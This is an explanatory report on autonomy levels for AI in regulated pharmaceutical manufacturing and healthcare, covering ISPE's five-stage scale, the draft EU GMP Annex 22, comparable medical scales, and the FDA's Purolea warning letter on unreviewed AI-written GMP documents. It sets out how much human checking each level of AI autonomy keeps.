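# Autonomy levels for AI in regulated healthcare and manufacturing, and the human checks each level keeps

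## What regulated industries must protect, and why they check AI outputs

Regulations require companies that make medicines and medical devices to show in writing that their equipment, software and procedures do what they should. Artificial intelligence (AI) now sorts vials on filling lines, screens reports of side effects, marks suspicious spots on scans and drafts quality records. For each use, someone has to decide how much the AI may do before a person looks at the result. Autonomy scales make that choice explicit. The best-developed scale for this kind of work comes from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) and has five stages, from an AI that only observes alongside the process to one that controls and corrects itself.

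### The good-practice rules

The rules for medicines are collectively called GxP, where the x stands for the activity a set of rules covers. Good clinical practice governs trials on people, good laboratory practice governs the safety studies that come before them, and good pharmacovigilance practice governs monitoring for side effects once a medicine is on sale. Good manufacturing practice, or GMP, governs production. AI is used in all of these activities. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counted more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, ranging from laboratory studies through clinical trials to manufacturing, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

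A patient cannot tell a contaminated vial from a sound one, and the manufacturer cannot test every vial it sells because a sterility test uses up the vial. If one vial in every thousand is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, the chance that the sample includes at least one contaminated vial is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. GMP therefore focuses mainly on the process. The manufacturer shows beforehand that the process yields good product, then keeps records to show that each batch followed it.

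The first half of that is validation, which is documented evidence that a system does what its intended use requires. To validate a new labelling machine, the manufacturer writes down what the machine must do, sets the tests and pass marks in advance, runs the tests, and records every result, including failures. After approval, the machine is under change control, which means nobody may alter it without first judging whether the tests need repeating.

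Regulated industries must protect data integrity, which means keeping records complete, accurate, attributable to whoever made them, and protected from undetected change. An analyst who repeats a failing test until it passes and keeps only the last printout has violated data integrity, even if every number on it is true. In software, the usual safeguard is an audit trail, an automatic log of who changed what and when.

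Someone also has to review the records and withhold approval when necessary. US regulations require every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit, usually called the quality unit, with authority to approve or reject materials, procedures and finished batches. In the European Union, a named professional called the Qualified Person certifies each batch before it goes on sale. The people who run production are responsible for volume and deadlines, so the rules leave the final decision to people without those responsibilities. The quality unit also handles deviations, which are departures from an approved procedure, and decides how serious each one was and whether the batch can still be sold.

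European regulators aim to protect patient safety, product quality and data integrity. Data integrity matters because an inspector who visits a factory every few years sees almost none of its production directly and has to judge it from the records. If the records are unreliable, nobody can show that the product was good or that patients were safe.

### Devices and medicines under separate rules

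Software used in patient care and software used to make medicines fall under different bodies of law, even when the technology is the same. For example, a neural network that finds diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs is a medical device, but a very similar network that finds cracks in glass vials is manufacturing equipment.

In the EU, the company that sells the retina software must obtain a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices, unless the software falls in the lowest-risk classes of device. The vial software generally gets no such certificate. The drug manufacturer validates it, and government inspectors may ask for the evidence when they visit. In the United States, the FDA oversees both through separate centres for drugs, biological products and devices, and has published a plan for aligning how those centres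 treat AI.

US law considers whether clinicians can check software's advice when deciding if the software is a medical device. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians has not counted as a device, provided that, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. If the clinician cannot review that basis, the same software can be regulated as a device.

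The two kinds of assessment sometimes overlap. An injector pen sold with the drug inside it needs both, and in October 2026 a European Medicines Agency group was still working to align notified bodies' opinions with the assessment of the medicine's quality, according to a news item beside GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. Industry associations have also asked European medicines regulators where decision-support tools end and medical-device software begins, but the regulators had no position when the question came up in February 2026. Britain has considered entirely new rules for the clinical side. *Summary minutes* (2025), from the MHRA, the country's medicines and devices regulator, records the first meeting of a national commission set up to advise on a new framework for AI products in healthcare.

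### Where the checks sit

Four terms describe the arrangements that clinics and factories use.

| Term | Meaning | In a clinic | In a factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI subsystem | The part of a larger computerised system that contains the AI model and what directly surrounds it | The module in a scan viewer that marks possible lung nodules, but not the viewer or the image archive | The classifier in a vial-inspection machine and the code that prepares its pictures, but not the conveyor |
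| Human verification | A person checks an AI output, before or after it takes effect, for every output or for a sample | A doctor reads an AI-drafted discharge letter before it goes out | An inspector re-examines a sample of the vials that the AI accepted |
| Human-in-the-loop | The AI gives an input and a person makes the decision | Software suggests a dose of a blood thinner and the doctor prescribes | Software proposes a risk class for a deviation and the quality unit decides |
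| Built-in control | A technical check inside the system stops, flags or limits an output | A heart-trace program gives no reading when an electrode is loose | The inspection machine sets a vial aside for a person when the model's confidence score is too low |

Human verification is the broader of the two human arrangements. In the vial example, the AI has already accepted the vials, so the inspector's sample can only reveal a mistake afterwards. In the deviation example, nothing takes effect until the quality unit acts. The last example in the table is a confidence threshold, the score below which a system withholds its answer and passes the case to a person. This control is built into the system but still needs a person available to take the case.

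These industries used second checks long before AI. US regulations require one person to add each ingredient to a batch and another to verify it. They also let suitable automated equipment take over one of these roles, as long as a person checks that the equipment performed the operation properly. So the law already allows a machine to replace some human checking, at least for weighing and dispensing.

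A trained model is harder to trust than a scale because engineers can list most of the ways a scale goes wrong. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, and when an input is unlike that data, the model may still return an answer that seems reasonable. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool built by a European client. It read descriptions of deviations, asked the person reporting them a few questions, and proposed a risk class and corrective actions. The quality team approved every classification. Months later, a periodic review compared the results by site and found that one site's deviations had always been classified as medium or low.

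The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and scored events too low when those words were missing, including some deviations that should have been rated high risk. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed company and gives no error counts, so we can't tell from it how often such errors happen. Still, it shows that a person can approve every output and miss an error that is visible only when many outputs are compared.

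### Draft Annex 22

In the EU's GMP guide, Annex 11 covers computerised systems in general, and a proposed Annex 22 would add specific rules for AI. EMA's working group of inspectors drafted Annex 22 with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectorates around the world align their standards. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the proposal is part of a package that also includes a revised Annex 11, which strengthens the requirements on audit trails and electronic signatures, and a revised Chapter 4 on documentation.

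PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to AI models in "critical" applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that are static, meaning that their parameters stay frozen during use, and deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. It excludes large language models and other generative AI, which it says "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use these models for less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

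For the models it does allow, the draft sets out a sequence of work that resembles ordinary validation:

- An expert in the process describes the intended use, including the rare variations in input that the model will meet.
- The expert then sets pass marks at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. A factory that wants to replace its human inspectors therefore has to know how good those inspectors are.
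- The developers never see the test data. Engineers who build models already use the word "validation" for a set of data on which they tune a model, and good results on that set do not count as the final test.
- During testing, the system records which features of the data led to each decision, and reviewers judge whether those features were relevant ones. A check of this kind might have exposed the deviation tool's dependence on the word "sterile".
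- In operation, the manufacturer watches for drift, a change over time in input data or conditions that can degrade the model's performance. Different lighting over an inspection camera is enough to cause it.

The draft also has clauses on human review, which tie the amount of review to how thoroughly the manufacturer tested the model.

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments in notes of a February 2026 meeting with industry, and expected the final document to be published by the end of that year. Many comments concerned the exclusions. ISPE asked the drafters to revise the restriction to fixed, deterministic models, and industry associations at the February meeting wanted generative AI to be allowed even in critical applications, provided there was a robust framework for managing the risk.

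O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, interviewed Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group. Cuddy said the drafters would consider whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic to how it affects the product and patient and how to reduce the risk. EMA then held an expert workshop on this point on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The final text may therefore drop or change the static and deterministic limits.

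The date for Annex 22 has slipped as well. In *European GMP Regulations*, Paris (2026) reported from an ISPE conference that the drafters had finished reviewing the comments by April. The inspectors plan to hand a final text to the European Commission by the end of 2026, according to ECA Academy's summary of their work plan, *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. But EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting of European regulators on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. Both dates can be right if the Commission needs a few weeks or months after the handover. On 4 November Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft. Until the Commission publishes a final version, the existing Annex 11 still applies to AI, as it does to any other software in the factory.

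The argument over human checks extends beyond manufacturing. EMA has been preparing separate guidance on AI in the monitoring of side effects, and when it surveyed regulators and companies on what to cover, human oversight ranked first in early results, according to EMA minutes. For manufacturing, EMA put more specific questions to experts in *Good manufacturing practice*, its announcement of the summer workshop. It asked how much human-in-the-loop oversight a manufacturer still needs once it has installed "guardrails" (built-in controls of many kinds), and what test data and failure analyses would justify relying on them. It also asked whether some critical decisions should be off limits to AI under any combination of guardrails and human oversight. These questions leave open what may replace a person's check, and how much evidence a manufacturer or hospital should have before removing it.

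## The five autonomy stages and the human check at each

ISPE's scale comes from its *GAMP Guide: Artificial Intelligence*, a 290-page book in the society's GAMP series on computerised systems. ISPE (2025) sells it for $500 to members and $975 to everyone else. According to ISPE's *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, the project grew out of the many questions that followed the release of the language model GPT-3, many of them about whether and how a company could validate AI. *The Role of Humans in the AI Age*, by the guide's three leaders, Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2026), gives the wording of the five stages and an example for most of them.

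An autonomy stage describes the arrangement around an AI subsystem, not how good the model is. A company could move a model from stage 1 to stage 2 without changing any of its parameters. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues the same for agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job.

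| Stage | What the AI subsystem does | Who decides | What a person checks, and when | If the AI is wrong | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs beside the process | People, without the AI | Nothing during the process; staff may compare results later | The process is unaffected | Inputs and outputs |
| 2 | Proposes an answer | A person, for each output | Every output, before it takes effect | The error takes effect only if the person accepts it | The proposal, the decision and any change |
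| 3 | Carries out a step | The AI, subject to correction | Unclear; a person can interrupt or override | The error stands until someone notices it | Outputs, overrides and corrections |
| 4 | Carries out a step and tests its own inputs and outputs against set limits | The AI inside the limits, a person outside them | The cases that the system flags | Inside the limits, the error takes effect unseen | Outputs, flags and how staff resolved them |
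| 5 | Carries out a step, controls itself and corrects itself | The AI | No routine check of outputs | The system tries to correct itself, and a bad correction can spoil later outputs | All of the above, plus every change to the model |

ISPE's definitions mention data collection only at stage 1. The rest of the last column follows from ordinary data-integrity rules. In *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment*, Stockton and Heitmann told O'Connell that a company retiring a model should keep the model, its inputs and its outputs traceable so that someone can still assess past decisions.

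### Stages 1 and 2: people make every decision

The intake of side-effect reports is a good example to follow through the stages because, according to ISPE, it could belong to more than one. Drug companies learn of suspected side effects from doctors, journal articles and clinical trials. Someone has to find the patient, medicine and event in each report and enter them in a safety database. A large language model can extract these details.

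At stage 1, the model reads the same reports as the staff, who still enter cases as before. The company stores the model's answers and later compares them with the staff's entries. If the model mistakes one drug for another, the error doesn't reach the safety database.

Clinical researchers use a similar arrangement. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 8,532 AI trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. He put 1,802 of them (21%) in "silent" evaluation, where the AI processes patients' data in real time but does not influence their care.

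A stage 1 system can become a stage 2 system in practice, though. The stages derive from an earlier scale in *AI Maturity Model for GxP Application* (Erdmann, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022), which allowed a stage 1 application to display recommendations to operators. The paper also warned that when such a system runs beside the process for a long time, operators may start using its results to justify their decisions. The AI is then supporting decisions, which is stage 2, but the company may never have validated it for that. Hiding the outputs from the people who run the process would avoid the problem.

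At stage 2, a staff member accepts or changes the extracted details before the case counts as entered. ISPE's definition requires "an active human decision step for all model outputs". Stockton and colleagues say that many current intake tools work this way. They also put radiology image analysis at stage 2, because a radiologist makes the final assessment and draws the conclusions for treatment.

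Erdmann and colleagues explain stage 2 through the "four-eyes" principle, under which one party proposes and another checks. The AI takes over one of these roles, so if two people used to handle each case, stage 2 can already replace one of them, though a person still makes every decision. If the software calculates several possible results, they want the operator to be able to choose among them.

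An error at stage 2 causes harm only if the reviewer lets it through, as the quality team did with the tool that underrated a packaging site's deviations. Stockton and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring how well the AI and its reviewers perform together, including the share of outputs that reviewers change or add to.

That share is hard to interpret, as they acknowledge. If reviewers change 2% of cases, the model may be wrong in 2% of cases, with reviewers catching every error, or wrong in 10%, with reviewers catching one error in five. The dashboard would show the same figure either way. To tell which is true, the company would need someone else to recheck a sample of the cases that reviewers accepted.

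The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S sets rules for medicines factories where a person makes the decision and the manufacturer has therefore tested the model less. The manufacturer must include the operator's responsibility in the description of the intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual job, and keep records. If the process is critical enough and the testing was light enough, staff may have to review or test every output.

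### Stages 3 to 5: outputs take effect without prior approval

At stage 3, the model itself enters the case in the safety database. Staff can correct the entry or stop the process. Erdmann and colleagues give the example of an operator interrupting a process that an AI application started automatically.

Drug safety specialists use their own terms for this change. RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI* quotes a report from a working group of CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations. The report distinguishes human-in-the-loop from "human-on-the-loop", where the machine decides or returns a result and a person checks it. These correspond roughly to ISPE's stages 2 and 3.

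Stage 4 adds built-in controls that determine when a person is needed. An intake system at this stage would file most cases on its own, but send a report to a person if it was unlike the kinds the system was tested on or if the system's confidence in the drug's name was too low. Stockton and colleagues would consider stage 3 or even stage 4 for recurring kinds of case, once a company has shown that extraction is reliable and consistent.

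Their main example of stage 4 is automated visual inspection. The machine checks for cracks, scratches, particles in the solution and wrong filling levels, mainly in injectable products. Thick liquids can produce optical effects that look like defects, and machine learning may help the machine avoid rejecting good containers because of them. People don't inspect individual containers. Before launch, they study the types of defect and how each appears in the data. Once the line is running, they watch aggregate results and look for drift.

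The sources differ on what should happen when a system crosses a limit. In the scheme of Erdmann and colleagues, the system stops and requests help from the operator when an input is clearly outside the defined range, while low-confidence outputs should lead to a request for retraining with new data. Under the draft Annex 22, the manufacturer considers having the model mark a result as "undecided" when confidence is very low. Retraining might help with future vials, but not with the one being inspected, so a factory would also need a rule for individual cases.

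The draft does not require a person to review each output of a model that the manufacturer has fully tested. The manufacturer monitors the model in operation instead. A static inspection model could therefore run at stage 4 under the draft. But an error that falls within the limits passes without human review, and how well the limits work depends on how well the manufacturer knows what can go wrong.

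At stage 5, the system also changes itself, for instance by reweighting its variables. ISPE's 2026 article has no example of this stage. Stockton and Heitmann said in the interview with O'Connell that a system that deploys new versions of itself needs thorough control of model changes, and criteria for stopping the system if it behaves unexpectedly.

### How much checking does stage 3 require?

Stage 3 has the vaguest definition of the five. ISPE says the AI makes decisions "with human user control and correction". That could mean that a person checks every output shortly after it takes effect, checks a sample, or only has a button to press if they notice something odd.

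Staff could check an intake system's work in any of three ways and still fit the definition. If the system processes 10,000 reports a month and gets 1% of them wrong, staff who check every entry will review all 100 faulty ones, while staff who check a random 5% will review about five. If staff only correct errors they happen to notice, nobody can predict how many they will see.

The published examples differ on how much people check at stage 3. Erdmann and colleagues describe a company moving to a mode in which people no longer control every instance, and add that sample checks "may be introduced" if the process is critical enough. On that reading, stage 3 doesn't require even a sample check. Stockton and colleagues, however, place LLM-drafted validation documents at stage 3. The model writes requirements, specifications and test scripts in minutes instead of weeks, and people then verify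 and refine the requirements, which seems to mean that they check the whole draft before anyone relies on it.

The 2026 example, in which a language model drafts documents, also sounds a lot like stage 2. In 2022, Erdmann and colleagues gave software that writes a report for an operator to approve as an example of stage 2. The person's role looks much the same in both examples. One possible difference is that the language model carries out a whole step of the work, whereas a stage 2 system only informs a decision, but the definitions don't make this clear. The stakes are lower in the 2026 example, since its authors say that drafting these documents has no direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

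The timing of the check is also open. A wrong database entry is easy to fix an hour later, but by then a wrongly accepted vial may already be in a patient. Some newer scales for AI agents take reversibility into account. Under the five-level scale in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an agent at level A3 may act only if a person approves the action, the action is reversible, or a mechanism limits the damage. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which is about regulated settings, treats approval and reversibility separately. The system's designers choose whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself and on what undoing it would require in practice.

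Writing "stage 3" in a validation plan leaves out most of what an inspector would want to know. The plan still has to state what share of outputs a person checks, how soon the check happens, and how the company will handle errors found after their effects have spread.

### The 2022 model and its two axes

Erdmann and colleagues, writing for a working group of ISPE's German, Austrian and Swiss affiliate, found no AI classification scheme specific to the life sciences. They saw that pilot projects risked stalling because nobody knew how to validate them. Their model had two axes. The first, "control design", covered the controls that the system takes over from people. Its five stages are essentially today's autonomy stages.

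They called the other axis "autonomy", and it meant something else: how the model gets updated. It ran from 0 to 5.

- **0:** The software uses fixed algorithms and no machine learning.
- **1:** The model is locked, so the same input always gives the same output. People retrain it by hand, either at regular intervals or when they judge it necessary. The authors called this by far the most common case.
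- **2:** The model is still locked, but the system tells its owner when retraining may be due, for example because the input data have shifted.
- **3:** Retraining is partly or fully automatic, and a person verifies the training data or approves the new version.
- **4:** The system learns on its own towards a measurable goal, such as the yield of a chemical reaction.
- **5:** The system learns without a clear metric and works out its own strategy. The authors imagine a translation program whose user starts making corrections in another language, and which in time begins translating into that language.

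The word "autonomy" has different meanings in the 2022 article and ISPE's current guide. For example, a vial-inspection machine might accept and reject vials by itself, call an operator when an image falls outside its limits, and use a locked model that engineers retrain by hand. This machine has control design 4 and autonomy 1 under the 2022 article, but is at autonomy stage 4 under the current guide.

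Mixing up the two vocabularies could cause serious mistakes. Someone who read the 2022 label "autonomy stage 1" in today's sense would think the machine only observes and needs no validation. Reading today's "autonomy stage 4" in the 2022 sense would suggest that the machine learns on its own, which the draft Annex 22 rules out for critical uses. The draft's restriction to static models applies to the updating axis and does not set how many outputs a person must check.

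In 2022, Erdmann and colleagues knew of no system in pharmaceutical production at control design stage 4 or 5, though they expected some to evolve. Four years later, Stockton and colleagues describe stage 4 as the natural place for AI-enabled visual inspection on highly automated lines. They don't name a factory or give error rates, so their article is better evidence of what ISPE's specialists now consider acceptable than of how well these systems perform.

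### Six validation levels

Erdmann and colleagues combined the two axes into six validation levels, which set the minimum evidence for each kind of system. Each level from III to V includes the requirements of the one before.

| Level | Kind of system | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| I | AI running in parallel to the process | No validation |
| II | Software without machine learning | Ordinary validation of computerised systems |
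| III | Trained model, locked between manual updates | Reasons for choosing the model, verified training data, a quality check after training, monitoring of inputs in use, and procedures for retraining |
| IV | Model that triggers its own retraining, while people control operation and updates at all times | Monitoring of model quality in use, control of the process that notifies staff, and validation of the human side, including overrides and qualifications |
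| V | As level IV, but people control operation only overall or by sample | Periodic retests on a defined set of data, assurance that the self-control works, and checks on a defined, risk-based sample of outputs |
| VI | AI that learns autonomously | No concept available in 2022 |

The paper describes a trade-off between daily human checking and technical controls. A company that keeps people checking outputs has a lot of work every day but needs fewer technical controls. To remove the people, it has to build and test more controls. The trade-off is clearest between levels IV and V. People still control updates at both levels, so the difference is how closely they watch the outputs. When they watch less, the company must retest the model periodically, show that its self-control works, and examine a sample.

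At level V, staff also have to stratify the sample by dividing the cases into groups and drawing from each, because a plain random sample can easily miss a problem confined to a small group. If the company with the faulty deviation tool had sampled by site and had someone rate those cases from scratch, it might have found the packaging site's problem sooner.

Elsewhere the levels follow the trade-off less well. In the paper's worked example, a system with a locked model stays at level III when the company stops having people check every output. The minimum evidence doesn't increase even though human checking has fallen, and the sample checks are optional. Level IV adds requirements mainly because the model starts to signal or trigger its own retraining, so the scheme is stricter about changes to the model than about reductions in human checking.

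The authors proposed all of this as a starting point. They reported no trial of whether, for example, systems at level V let fewer errors through than systems with less evidence behind them. They left the detailed requirements to each company's assessment of intended use and risk.

### How medical scales compare

Medicine has several autonomy scales, and their numbering doesn't match ISPE's. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to report services for payment. Since 2021 its code panel has sorted AI services into three classes. In May 2026 the panel tightened the definitions because applicants found the boundaries unclear, especially the one between the first two classes. The panel has so far accepted 43 codes classified this way, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

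AMA's *CPT Appendix S* defines the classes by what the software puts out. Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a score or drawing a conclusion, and a doctor has to interpret it. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score. Autonomous software interprets the data by itself and recommends a diagnosis or treatment, or goes on to start one. The autonomous class has three levels:

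- At Level I, the software recommends and a doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation.
- At Level II, the software is about to act, and the doctor gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action beforehand, for instance through an alert.
- At Level III, the software starts treatment automatically and continues unless a doctor intervenes. The doctor reviews its performance, typically over several interventions.

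The AMA would class software that highlights a spot on a lung scan as assistive, software that turns the scan into a cancer risk score as augmentative, and software that recommends a biopsy as autonomous at Level I. All three are at ISPE's stage 2 if a doctor decides each time. So a product the AMA classes as autonomous can still do nothing without a doctor's agreement.

AMA's Level II has no real counterpart in ISPE's scale. The doctor can stop the action before it takes effect, as at ISPE's stage 2, but the system doesn't need the doctor's approval to act. If the doctor misses the alert, the treatment goes ahead, whereas at stage 2 nothing would happen. Level III is close to ISPE's stage 3 but slightly more specific, since it has the doctor look at results over a series of interventions.

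The surgical-robot scale measures how much of the planning and cutting the machine does. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. It put 42 at level 1, where the surgeon controls the robot continuously. Four were at level 2 and could carry out preprogrammed actions for a specific task, such as removing prostate tissue with a water jet. Three reached level 3 because they could also generate a plan for the individual patient. It found none at level 4, where the robot performs whole procedures with minimal human intervention, or at level 5, where it operates without people.

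The more autonomous robots in this group more often had clinical test data, as Erdmann and colleagues would want. Such data accompanied all three robots at level 3 and three of the four at level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. Only seven robots were above level 1, however, and Lee and colleagues caution that risk depends on the procedure as well as the level. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, so the scale mostly describes conventional automation.

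Surgeons disagree about how to apply these levels. Lee and colleagues rated a bone-milling robot at level 3, while Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robots of this kind at level 4 of a similar scale. Both teams describe a surgeon who approves a plan and then watches the robot cut. Lee and colleagues give weight to the surgeon's approval, while Gumbs and colleagues look at whether a human hand or a machine alters the tissue. In ISPE's terms, approving the plan resembles stage 2 and supervising the cutting resembles stage 3. ISPE's definitions refer to a step or part of a process, so one device can have two stages.

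Gumbs and colleagues also place pacemakers at level 5 "in all but name", because they sense, decide and act for years without a clinician. ISPE's stage 5 is different because it involves self-correction, and a pacemaker can work without people while running a fixed program that it never corrects.

The newest of these scales covers medical agents, which plan a task, retrieve records, use other software, and combine the results. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, propose three levels. At level 1, the agent answers queries or fills in report templates, and a clinician confirms every decision. At level 2, it breaks down the task and uses tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the output before any clinical action. At level 3, it runs the whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling the follow-up, and calls in a person only for exceptions.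 They found no current system that fully reaches level 3.

The table matches the scales by what the person has to do. The matches are approximate.

| ISPE stage | AMA class | Surgical robots (Lee and colleagues) | Medical agents (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: runs alongside | No match | No match | No match |
| 2: a person decides on each output | Assistive, augmentative and autonomous Level I | Level 3, while the surgeon reviews the plan | Levels 1 and 2 |
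| 3: the AI acts and a person can correct it | Autonomous Level III | Levels 2 and 3, while the robot works under supervision | No match |
| 4: the AI acts and calls a person for exceptions | No match | Level 4, in part | Level 3 |
| 5: the AI corrects itself | No match | No match | No match |

None of the three medical scales has a level for an AI that only observes, although Rokach's own four-level scale starts with one. The top level of his scale covers systems that adjust treatment without a person reviewing each decision. He counted 184 trials of such systems, about 2% of the total. Of these, 125 tested automatic control of blood glucose in diabetes and ten tested control of anaesthesia or sedation. He thinks closed loops have begun to take hold where a stable signal from the body, such as the glucose level, can serve as continuous feedback, but most of medicine has no such signal.

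The same level number can mean very different amounts of human checking. A level 3 agent in Zhu and colleagues' scheme runs the workflow and calls a person for exceptions. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a level 3 agent may only draft and queue orders, messages and referrals, and a clinician must independently review each one before it goes out. The second agent would be at ISPE's stage 2. A hospital comparing two products sold as "level 3" would need to ask each supplier whether an order can reach a patient before a clinician has seen it.

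## The case for a human decision on every critical output

One way to settle how much checking should remain is to require a qualified person to decide on every critical output before it takes effect. "Critical" has the same meaning here as in the draft Annex 22 from PIC/S. Under this rule, critical work can go no higher than stage 2 on ISPE's scale. A model may propose that a deviation is minor or that a patient needs a lower dose, but a person must agree before anything happens, even if the model is right almost every time.

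### Accountability, rare errors and the law

Supporters of this view usually start with accountability. In *What You're Not Told by AI*, an opinion piece on ISPE's blog, Hubmayr argues that an AI can draft a specification or propose a procedure but cannot release a batch, validate a process or own a regulatory obligation. If a batch harms patients, an inspector can question the person who released it, and the authorities can bar that person from releasing another, but they can do neither to a model. The signer also has a personal reason to check closely before signing.

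The law already treats outsourcing this way. A drug company that pays a contractor to make or test its product stays responsible for the product's quality, whatever the two agreed. European medicines regulators took the same position on AI in February 2026, when they told industry associations that the companies that run trials and apply for approvals are ultimately responsible for compliant practices (EMA, 2026).

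Testing can't rule out rare errors, and some of them kill people. Suppose a company tests a model for side-effect reports on 3,000 cases and finds no serious mistakes. If the true rate were one serious mistake in 1,000, the company would see a clean result about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So it can rule out rates above one in 1,000 with roughly 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 10,000 reports a month, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about ten serious mistakes. A person who reads every report might catch them before they enter the database.

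Existing law also reserves some decisions for people. A model could not serve as the EU's Qualified Person, however accurate it was. In the US, the quality unit must approve procedures and specifications, and in 2026 the FDA applied that duty to documents written by AI.

### The Purolea warning letter

FDA investigators spent three days in October 2025 at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. Their visit led to the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58*, dated 2 April 2026.

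Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents wrote its drug product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A specification sets the limits a product has to meet, and a master production record gives the ingredients, quantities and steps staff follow for every batch. Purolea did not review these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with GMP. The FDA cited this as a violation of the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

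The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation. When they pointed this out, the firm said it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. The FDA called this "overreliance on artificial intelligence".

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendation from an AI agent". The firm must also notify the FDA before restarting, and the agency advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

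That condition is very close to the flat rule and has no exemption for low-risk outputs, but it binds only one firm. Hubmayr treats it as a requirement for every manufacturer, which goes further than the letter. The regulation behind it applies to every drug manufacturer in the US market, but it concerns procedures and specifications and doesn't settle whether a person must confirm each vial that a machine accepts. PharmTech (2026), a trade magazine, more cautiously calls the letter an enforcement example about AI in manufacturing documentation.

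The letter still marks a change in what the FDA examines. Its earlier warning letters about AI dealt with whether an AI system was a medical device, according to *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. This one concerned how a manufacturer used AI in its own quality work. The letter doesn't mean the agency opposes AI, an attorney told Eglovitch in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026).

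The case is weak evidence about the dangers of AI, though. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the facility, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released batches without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. A firm run like this might well have skipped process validation without any AI. The FDA did not identify a specific mistake in any of the AI-written documents, and we don't know what the firm had asked its agents. The agents also only drafted documents and gave advice, so we can learn little from the case about a model that inspects vials or adjusts a dose.

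The Purolea case complicates one judgement in ISPE's guidance. Stockton, Staib and Heitmann regard drafting validation documents as work with no direct effect on patients, and they place it at stage 3. Purolea's agents, however, wrote the recipes and limits for the drugs themselves. A wrong quantity in a master production record would go into every batch that staff made from it, so whether AI drafting counts as critical depends on the document.

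### The trade in draft Annex 22

The draft Annex 22's rules for a person who decides with input from a model are in clauses 3.3 and 10.5. Both apply only where "the effort to test such model has been diminished". Clause 3.3 covers the operator's responsibility, training and consistency, and clause 10.5 covers records and the review of outputs, possibly all of them.

Bhandari, the consultant who described the faulty deviation tool in Pharmaceutical Online, reads the two clauses as saying that a company may test the model less in exchange for making the reviewer a documented and monitored part of the process. In his experience, companies find the requirement for the reviewer harder to meet. Most of them test software routinely but have little experience of proving that someone's reviews are consistent.

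Factories already do this for some manual jobs. Before people inspect vials by eye, manufacturers commonly test them on a set that includes containers with known defects, and repeat the test at intervals. A company with a deviation tool could similarly take old deviations whose correct risk class it knows, attach a wrong proposal to some of them, mix them into the reviewers' normal work and count how many wrong proposals the reviewers change. The draft doesn't prescribe this method, but its phrase "like any other manual process" points towards it.

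Whether human review makes up for lighter testing depends on numbers the company may not have. Suppose a thoroughly developed and tested model would be wrong in 1% of cases, and the company instead uses a less tested model that is wrong in 4%. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors leaves 1.2% of all cases wrong, which is worse than using the better model with no reviewer. To break even, the reviewer has to catch 75%. And since the company tested its model only lightly, it may not know that the error rate is 4%, so it can't work out how good the reviewer needs to be.

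The draft's requirement to measure the process a model replaces is a partial answer. A company that knows how well its staff classify deviations by themselves could compare them with staff who use the tool. But it shouldn't assume that the old figure still holds, because judging a ready-made proposal is a different task from classifying a deviation from scratch.

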